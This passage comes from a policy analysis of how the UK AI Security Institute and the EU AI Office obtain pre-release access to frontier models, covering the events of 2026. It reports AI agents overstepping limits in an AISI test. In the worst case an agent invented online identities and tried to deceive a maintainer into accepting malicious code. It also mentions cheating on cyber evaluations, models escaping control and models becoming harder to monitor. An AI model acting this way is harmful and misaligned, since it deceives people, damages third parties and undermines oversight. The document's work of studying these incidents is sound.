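Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements predicts that developers would offer more while a law seemed likely, and less as it became less likely. The first prediction fits reasonably well. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly withheld early access in spring 2024, when the government was not threatening them with legislation, but both gave it that autumn under a new government that was. AISI was openly hoping for more power at the time, so the prospect of powers did not drive them away.

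The second half fits only Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro the month after the reports of delay. But Google was also in a hurry to get the model to users, and it later cooperated again. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI its deepest access after the British law had become less likely. If the threat of that law had been the main reason for their cooperation, we would expect them to have started cooperating less in 2025.

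Other threats of regulation may have kept developers cooperating. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, linked OpenAI's and Anthropic's closer relations with government testers to the industry's wish to avoid strict rules in Britain and the United States. AISI had also become better at finding flaws, which made its help more useful to developers. The dates alone don't show which of these explains the cooperation.

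### The August 2026 report and the freedom to publish

In January 2025 Irving told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and added that it was hard to avoid that kind of relationship in a purely voluntary system. His remarks support premise B3, that an institute without powers will soften or withhold unwelcome findings, although he did not say that AISI had ever done so.

A report that AISI published on 4 August 2026 supports the opposite conclusion. In late July, its staff ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents using several models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Cyber Daily. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

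In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. The report described "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American.

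AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, began investigating within an hour, and published its findings a week later. It named both companies' models, although it depended on both companies for access. It was also open about its own part, and its 35-page technical report listed five factors that might have contributed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, but had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online.

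This is good evidence that AISI will publish something embarrassing, but the case was unusual. Strangers had received the agents' messages and might have worked out what had happened, so silence would have been risky. Mythos 5 had also been in use since June, so the report could not spoil its launch. A finding that only AISI and the developer knew about, a week before a release, would be a much harder test of AISI's independence.

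AISI has published other unwelcome results. In February 2026 it described an automated way of defeating even the best-defended AI systems, and in July it reported cheating in all of its tests of models' cyber capabilities. These findings make B3 less plausible as a description of all AISI's work, but they don't reveal what it has left out.

No public document appears to settle whether a developer may read an AISI report before publication, ask for changes or delay its release. The government says that AISI aims to publish "where possible", given commercial and security sensitivities. TIME reported that AISI often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them, partly to protect intellectual property. Officials would probably need to consult a developer to know which details are commercially sensitive, but this would not necessarily give the developer a veto. The week between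 the July discovery and the August report left little time for a long dispute.

Parliament has had difficulty questioning AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) requested a meeting with AISI in July, as part of its inquiry into AI and work, and waited almost two months for an answer. A committee that could see the agreements in confidence could at least check whether developers have a right to delay publication. It could also compare AISI's drafts with the published versions, the only direct way to find out whether AISI's wish to stay on good terms with developers has changed what it reports.

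## Britain's loss and recovery of access in autumn 2026, and the case for statutory powers

Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked American developers to make British testers wait for new models. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. Much of what has been reported about the weeks in between comes from unnamed officials in London and Washington.

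### The model AISI did not receive

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. About a week later, the Financial Times cited unnamed people in the British government as saying that AISI had not tested the model, although comparable American organisations had received it.

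AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that its trusted relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This was a weaker claim than Narayan's in July that AISI had evaluated the leading developers' recent "core frontier models", because de Zoete's would still be true if AISI missed several more releases.

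The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. But in 2025, Google had given AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

Anthropic declined to comment on why it had left AISI out. When it announced the model, it said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times story.

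A general restriction on foreigners fits the reported facts better than two other possible explanations. One is that Anthropic had paused cyber evaluations by outside testers in August, but that would not explain why American organisations reportedly received Mythos 5.1. The other is that Anthropic was retaliating against AISI, which had embarrassed it that month with a report on Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions. Nobody has reported such retaliation, and OpenAI, which the report also named, gave AISI its next major model. TNW noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

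### The American request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold new models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

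A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The account therefore had support from people in both the US and Britain, but neither government had published the request. OpenAI declined to comment.

The senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American officials either had not applied the policy to Astra or had finished with the model in time for AISI to test it. June's executive order already gave them up to 30 days with a model before a developer shared it with "other trusted partners". The September request may have been an attempt to enforce that sequence. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid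 rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration has refused to publish its security framework, so outsiders cannot check.

It is also unclear which models AISI missed. The new models had already launched when Politico's story appeared, so AISI's staff could probably use the public versions. They would have lost the chance to warn a developer before the launch, and perhaps access to versions without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, however, had no public version they could use.

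Narayan announced the recovery in a speech in London. He said the government had worked with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The report described the outcome as the reversal of an American policy. The Telegraph, which first reported the story, wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

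The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. Politico had not listed Google among the companies that received the White House's request, so his announcement does not establish that AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1, or the September models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the interval between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. If the interruption began with the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted about 40 days. Press reports of Narayan's speech mention no written agreement with Washington, and he did not promise that access would last. He told Bloomberg that a country using someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would hold. He was nevertheless very confident that AISI would be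 able to test the latest models.

### Whose goodwill failed

In September, AISI wanted access to Mythos 5.1, did not get it, and had no law to invoke. This supports premise B1 of the goodwill argument, that a developer without a legal duty can refuse access at will. Since AISI had no enforcement powers, fear of them cannot explain the loss of access.

But another government reportedly caused the loss of access. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been willing to cooperate, and held back because they did not want to anger the White House. Critics of the voluntary system mostly warn of a different problem, that developers will stop cooperating when it no longer suits them. The arrangement also depended on the goodwill of the US government, and AISI has much less to offer that government than it has to offer the companies.

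The episode provides almost no evidence about whether enforcement powers make developers less candid. Testing that would require comparing what their staff told an institute before and after it gained powers, and AISI's powers did not change that autumn. Nobody has reported whether engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic spoke less freely to its testers during those weeks.

The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper argued that AISI should not become a regulator because it would lose its trusted position. The events of autumn 2026 weaken that argument, because AISI still had that position in September when it lost access to a model. Supporters could reply that trust helped to restore access, since Narayan attributed the outcome to a long-standing relationship with the United States. But that is trust between governments, which need not depend on whether AISI has powers over companies.

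American politics could still give Britain a new reason to hesitate to legislate. Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, argued on LinkedIn that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In his view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

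If McBride is right, a British access law might provoke Washington into restricting access even if developers stayed as open as before, a risk the silencing argument omits. But Washington intervened in September, when Britain had no such law.

### A British duty and an American instruction

Suppose that before September Britain had passed a law requiring developers to give AISI each new model 30 days before releasing it in Britain, or pay a fine. American officials want the first 30 days alone with the model, and ask developers not to share it abroad until the officials have finished. A developer completes a model and hopes to launch it everywhere 30 days later.

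The sums of money in this example are invented. The new model would add £1 million a day to the developer's British sales, which are otherwise worth £1 billion a year. If the developer defied Washington, it would face a one-in-ten chance of a ban like June's, which would cost it £20 million a day in worldwide sales for 19 days, or £380 million. Defying Washington would therefore cost £38 million on average.

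| Developer's choice | British duty | American request | Cost to the developer | When AISI gets the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give AISI the model at once | Met | Defied | £38 million on average | Day 0 |
| Wait for Washington, but launch in Britain on time | Broken | Met | The British fine | Day 30, as the public does |
| Wait for Washington, and launch in Britain on day 60 | Met | Met | £30 million | Day 30, a month before the British public |
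| Leave the British market | Does not apply | Met | £1 billion a year | Never |

With these numbers, the developer launches in Britain a month late if the fine is above £30 million, and launches on time and pays the fine if it is lower. It has little reason to leave Britain, because even four late launches a year would cost it £120 million, far less than its British business is worth. A developer with few British customers might decide differently, especially if it expected other countries to copy the law.

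A large enough fine, then, would let AISI test the model before British customers used it. But AISI would still have to wait for the Americans to finish. By then American customers would already be using the model, so AISI would find any danger too late to protect them.

A late launch would also harm Britain, because organisations use models such as Mythos to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Minval Politika reported that British officials were already worried in September about the security and economic effects of falling behind in access to such models. A minister might well waive part of the 30 days for a model that hospitals wanted for their own defence, and developers would learn to expect such waivers.

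This hypothetical law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not released the model in Britain. Parliament could instead require access to any model released anywhere in the world. But as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged in its November report, firms in the United States and China make most of the leading models, beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach". Britain could still fine a company that had staff or customers in the country, but the US government would probably object to Britain fining an American company for what it had done at home with a model that nobody in Britain could use.

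A legal order from Washington would narrow the developer's choices further. June's export directive, as quoted by RUSI, barred access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". Taken literally, that covers most of AISI's testers, so giving them the model would risk a penalty in the United States, whatever British law required. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but a developer planning a launch could not have counted on that.

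A British law might be more effective against an informal request. Parliament could write the law to excuse a developer from its duty only where foreign law forbade it to comply. A private call from the White House would not be a valid excuse, so the developer could ask for a formal order. American officials would then have to decide whether to issue one against an ally, in a form that a court could examine. They did not face that choice in September 2026 because the companies had no British legal duty to cite.

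Conflicting instructions could also make developers less candid. An engineer whose employer had received the White House's request might reasonably ask a lawyer before discussing a new model with AISI. According to the silencing argument, this kind of legal vetting would follow once an institute gained approval powers, but American pressure could cause it while AISI has no powers.

Washington had nothing to do with other failures of access, such as Google's late handover of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the short time AISI reportedly had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A legal duty to provide access by a set date would address both problems fairly directly. These failures are a stronger argument for a British statute than the September events that revived demand for one.

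### What the Commons committee recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, and the second was the lack of statutory powers for access to models. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, the disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". A duty to hand over models would not fix the last of these problems, because it arises after testing.

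The committee credited developers' voluntary cooperation and skilled staff with making AISI's "invaluable work" possible, and said Britain should protect and strengthen both. It also wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, that regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service.

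Several of these powers would be hard to use against foreign developers. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could hardly stop an American company from training one in the United States. The committee also asked ministers to set out, within three months, what they would negotiate during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, including cooperation on model access. An agreement with Washington on who tests models and when would do more to prevent another loss of access like September's than a British fine could, though the committee insisted that talks must not delay safeguards at home.

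The committee wanted developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This rule would address the complaint that AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final configuration, because a developer that significantly changed a model's safeguards after the test would have to submit it again.

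Former employees of AI companies told the committee that commercial pressure, contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee asked for mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and for protected channels for whistleblowers. These channels matter for the silencing argument because officials could learn bad news even if the company was unwilling to share it. An engineer who suspected that a model had recognised a test could tell the regulator even if her employer's lawyers had advised silence. A wary employer might let fewer people see such results, so whistleblowing could only partly replace the company's own candour.

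### Support for powers from campaigners and a developer

Campaigners renewed their calls for compulsion in response to the Mythos 5.1 story. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", according to TNW. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had already proposed making AISI the regulator under a law prohibiting the pursuit of AI smarter than people. As regulator, AISI would have to decide whether a company's research was legal, so developers would have far more reason to be cautious when talking to it than they would under a simple duty to hand over models.

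The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 for the power to approve models before they reach the market. This power would have given Britain more leverage over a developer that wanted to sell a model there, because the developer could not simply pay a fine and launch. But for Mythos 5.1, it would have been as useless as an access duty unless Parliament had extended it to releases abroad.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also supports legislation. In a November essay he proposed principles for AI laws that included testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His company withheld Mythos 5.1, so his support is some evidence that a developer can refuse a voluntary test and still accept a compulsory one. He might still object to a British law that put his company in conflict with its own government.

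### The defence of voluntary testing

In January 2025 the Labour government agreed with an earlier parliamentary committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The statute ministers then had in mind might therefore still have left access voluntary.

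In June 2025, an MP asked whether the government would make testing before release mandatory. The minister Feryal Clark replied in July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. In October, Narayan answered a similar question by describing AISI's voluntary work. On 4 September 2026, three days after the release of Mythos 5.1, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering statutory requirements.

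Narayan's main argument is that Britain's skilled testers have won access that no country outside the United States has obtained by law. The loss of access to Mythos 5.1 weakens that argument but does not refute it, because AISI tested Astra at about the same time. Ministers could add that a law would not have overridden the White House. That is largely true of September's events, but it does not address complaints about short tests and late access in cases where no foreign government is involved.

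Officials also argue that fixed rules become outdated. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit the way technology is developing. This is a good reason not to write a list of tests into an Act, but a weaker objection to a duty to hand over models, since officials could change the tests without changing the law.

The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper gives ministers only limited support. It opposed turning AISI into a regulator, but it also found that many existing regulators lacked the money, powers and expertise to deal with AI, and suggested that frontier models might need a more centralised approach. A separate regulator that could demand models on AISI's behalf would be consistent with that position.

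Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could give AISI a right to access models, but they want AISI to depend less on early access. It could help British firms that test AI systems to win business, and lead research on subjects such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Several national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. This would still give AISI useful work if Washington intervened again. But none of this work would show what an unreleased model can do, and finding that out is the main reason for giving an institute early access.

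Ministers have also neglected an easier measure that needs no statute. In May 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit a model for testing before release, according to WiredGov. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might dislike the attention, and naming would also show whether missed tests were rare or common. But in January 2026 Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing. If ministers had adopted the committee's proposal, Britain itself would have had to announce that it had lost access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic would have had to decide whether to blame Washington.

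### AISI's November letter and the prime minister's answer

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had it published the next day. He read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees. AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

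The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that AISI also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. In the passages quoted in those two accounts, AISI does not ask for powers over developers. It describes a danger and leaves the remedy to ministers, which is consistent with its role as an adviser. An institute that depends on developers' cooperation might also hesitate to ask publicly for the power to compel it, although its predecessors said in 2024 that they welcomed a statutory footing.

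Burnham's response relied on persuasion and diplomacy. He asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's expertise in evaluating their models. He also proposed an international agreement for the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, under which developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they managed those risks. 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions no power to compel access to models. Governments usually have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* was not due until January 2027.

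The same announcement shows that ministers are willing to compel disclosure elsewhere. Their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services, data centres and managed IT services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with heavier fines for those that don't comply. A data centre would be legally required to report a serious attack by an AI agent, while the agent's developer would only be asked by the prime minister to be open about it. Ministers may think that developers need gentler treatment because most are foreign and AISI relies on their help, but they don't make that argument in the announcement.

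The letter also shows a gap in proposals for access before release. If companies use new models internally to build the next ones, the danger that AISI described could arise months before anyone plans a launch. Legally required access 30 days before release would then come too late. The Commons committee included controls on internal use among its ten gaps, but a regulator could enforce them only if it knew the model existed, and it would probably have to learn that from the developer or one of its employees.

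## The European Union's AI Office, which can demand access

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained powers that neither CAISI nor AISI has. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself and punish a developer that obstructs it. By then, European officials had spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, which AISI had already tested. The wider record gives little support to the explanation that Anthropic trusted AISI because the institute lacked these powers and avoided the AI Office because it was about to gain them.

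### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, these developers must all document their models. If a model could cause large-scale harm, its developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect it from cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, describes the several steps of enforcement.

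- **Requests for information (Article 91).** The AI Office can ask for documents, and for anything else it needs to check that a developer is complying. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
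- **Corrective measures.** It can require a developer to change its practices and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.
- **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

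The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out what access the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. It can demand the model's source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while testers use it. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, and more. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. British officials negotiated a similar promise about logs in 2023, but the companies refused to give them the weights.

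On paper, the AI Office can obtain deeper access than any developer is known to have given AISI. But the Act does not entitle it to see each new model before release. To demand access, the Commission has to adopt a decision about a particular model, specifying the access it wants and the deadline.

The AI Office may not be able to demand access to an unreleased model. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official said the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If that is right, the AI Office could investigate an escape but would struggle to demand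 access to a model still contained in the laboratory.

The Commission has one power that comes close to blocking a release. In urgent cases, if it sees a risk of serious harm and has provisionally found an infringement, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This is weaker than binding approval, because the Commission must first find a probable breach. But a developer with an alarming test result could reasonably see this power as a reason not to disclose it.

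The implementing rules do little to protect developers that volunteer information. They keep trade secrets from being published, but they don't stop the Commission from using what a developer tells it as evidence of an infringement. Anyone who volunteers information is also taken to have agreed that, if their documents become part of a case against another company, the Commission may show them to that company's side. Usually only named outside advisers would see the full versions, and they could use them only in that case and related court proceedings. Even so, if a developer warned the AI Office about a weakness common to several companies' models, a rival's lawyers might read the warning.

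The rules on outside experts may also affect the quality of evaluations. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous twelve months. This protects independence, but it could count against the testers who know the models best, who usually gained that knowledge by working with developers.

### A year of duties without enforcement

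For the first year, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. The two sides dealt with each other mainly through a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Developers can choose to sign the code to show that they meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral all signed. Punto Informatico reported that signing committed them to reducing risks, reporting security incidents and correcting problems.

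The code gave the AI Office a reason to talk to developers regularly. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who runs a firm that represents developers in Europe, described the office's supervision in this period as "very cooperative". The Commission also planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists until its investigative powers began, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025).

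In this respect the code worked much like the American and British memoranda, except that everyone knew when enforcement would start. Unlike the polluter in Segerson and Miceli's model, the developers who signed the code already faced a law, so they had good reason to build a good record with the officials who would soon enforce it. Mythos showed how much access that incentive could produce.

### How Europe sought Mythos

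AISI had already examined Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The model was the first to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, TNW reported. Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology companies and to about 40 other organisations it did not name.

European governments knew much less. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's said it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. That agency had not been able to test Mythos. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the code of practice, but the Commission did not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

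On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. That month, thirty members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission asking it to obtain Mythos for ENISA.

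OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission a new model that could find and exploit security flaws, Politico reported on 11 May. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, George Osborne, the former British chancellor, led the talks for OpenAI and said it was also contacting national governments. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

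Later in May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, and reports of an agreement in principle followed around the start of June. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The American export ban in June complicated the talks, and even after Washington eased it, foreign institutions did not know whether they could get the model. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also withheld from AISI.

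### Whether the coming powers kept Mythos away

Most of this delay came before the AI Office could compel anyone. That weakens the idea that its powers deterred Anthropic from cooperating, but does not rule it out, because Anthropic knew the powers were coming. It might have feared that officials would use what they learned in May once their powers began in August. However, holding back would have gained it only a few months if the AI Office could then demand the model anyway.

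A better reason for doubt is that none of the national cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted is known to have tested Mythos that April either. Unlike the AI Office, these agencies do not supervise general-purpose models, so Anthropic had less to fear from showing them Mythos. Anthropic had restricted the model mainly to American organisations, and AISI was an exception among foreign bodies.

AISI also had more to offer. It had more than 100 technical staff and had worked with Anthropic since 2024. The AI Office had over 140 staff by June, but only a little over 40 worked in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politico had reported in April that some AI Office officials considered it understaffed. The Decoder blamed rigid pay and slow recruitment for weak European testing, which it thought explained the lack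 of access better than overregulation did. If developers share models in return for useful help, AISI was the more attractive partner regardless of the powers the AI Office was about to gain.

Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, argued that Anthropic could leave the EU out because it had not put Mythos on the European market, where it would have had binding obligations. This is compatible with a version of the silencing argument, since a developer could avoid the EU's powers by keeping a model out of Europe. But Anthropic was also withholding Mythos from the American public, citing the danger of cyberattacks.

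OpenAI faced the same law as Anthropic and offered its model without being compelled, which is the best evidence that enforcement powers don't necessarily end voluntary cooperation. It may have wanted to benefit from Anthropic's poor relations with Brussels, as LaCasse suggests, but the prospect of fines did not deter it. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

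| Model | When AISI had it | When ENISA had it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mythos | Before release | No known access |
| Mythos 5 | Interim results only, for lack of time, according to an MP | September, three months after release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | About a week after launch |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not before release | Not by 10 September |

AISI still received Astra first. A supporter of the silencing argument could cite this, since it fits premise A4, that developers bring models later to a body with power over them. But ENISA, like AISI, has no power to fine OpenAI, and OpenAI had been working with AISI for two years.

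It may matter more that both companies gave their models to ENISA and neither is reported to have given them to the AI Office. The companies might have wanted to avoid dealing with the enforcer. But they might also have chosen ENISA because its job is to help defend European computer systems and the members of Parliament had asked for it by name. The choice would not have kept much from the enforcer, since ENISA advises the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs.

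There is no better evidence for the opposite conclusion, that the new powers secured access to Mythos. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers began, and Clubic presented this as an early application of the Act. But Anthropic had already made its offer in May, the Commission credited "constructive engagement", and nobody has reported a formal demand for the model. The Commission did not say whether its new powers had influenced the outcome.

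### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers in the last week of August. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, which must be closer than Mondaq's date of 29 August, because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed them in an interview published on 26 August (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

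In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside testers, what they did with those testers' recommendations and how they monitored models in public use. It sent another set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name the recipients, but in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies it was questioning.

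If the AI Office asks a developer what outside testers such as AISI recommended and whether the developer acted on it, advice from an institute without enforcement powers may reach a regulator that can fine the developer. Careful lawyers might then ask AISI to put less in writing, though nobody has reported that this has happened.

Accounts differ on how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies must answer by law, but the Commission can fine a company for not answering only after sending a second request. A developer could therefore delay for a while, but had little to gain from it, because officials would know which questions it had left unanswered and, as in Milgrom's model, would be suspicious of the silence. Every company had replied by 9 November, according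 to Virkkunen in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

These replies show that developers answer direct questions when a regulator can fine them. They provide almost no evidence that the companies were candid, because the Commission has not published the answers and outsiders cannot tell what the companies left out.

In August, Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent safety requests to every developer, because it had already had a "very close dialogue" with some of them. The copyright requests likewise went to companies that had not published the required summaries or had not joined informal talks. If talking informally spares a company a formal request, enforcement powers give it a reason to volunteer information rather than stay silent. This is roughly how Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions is supposed to work.

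But the AI Office sent requests even after OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about that summer's incidents, which it found insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report. By November, Virkkunen was also saying that the first requests had gone to all the main AI companies. A developer that heard both statements could not be sure that openness would spare it anything.

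### What developers reported, and what they left out

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about attacks by the companies' models on other organisations before the incidents became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies already had a duty to report serious incidents, and enforcement was imminent, so they were not acting purely out of goodwill. But the approaching deadline does not seem to have made either company disclose less.

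In September, OpenAI was less forthcoming about a security incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had filed no formal incident report. The AI Office nevertheless knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but does not make entirely clear how serious they must be. OpenAI may have concluded that this one did not qualify, or it may have wanted to avoid a formal document that officials could later use against it. The second explanation would fit premise A3, under which a developer provides what the law requires and little else.

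The RubyGems case fits A3 imperfectly, however, because OpenAI kept talking to officials without filing the formal report. It is better evidence that a vague duty lets developers choose whether to report. Herbosch (2026), a member of the AI Office's scientific panel, concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered the Hugging Face attack but might not cover future incidents. A safeguard that fails inside a closed test may also not be reportable, because of the exemption for testing.

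The 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

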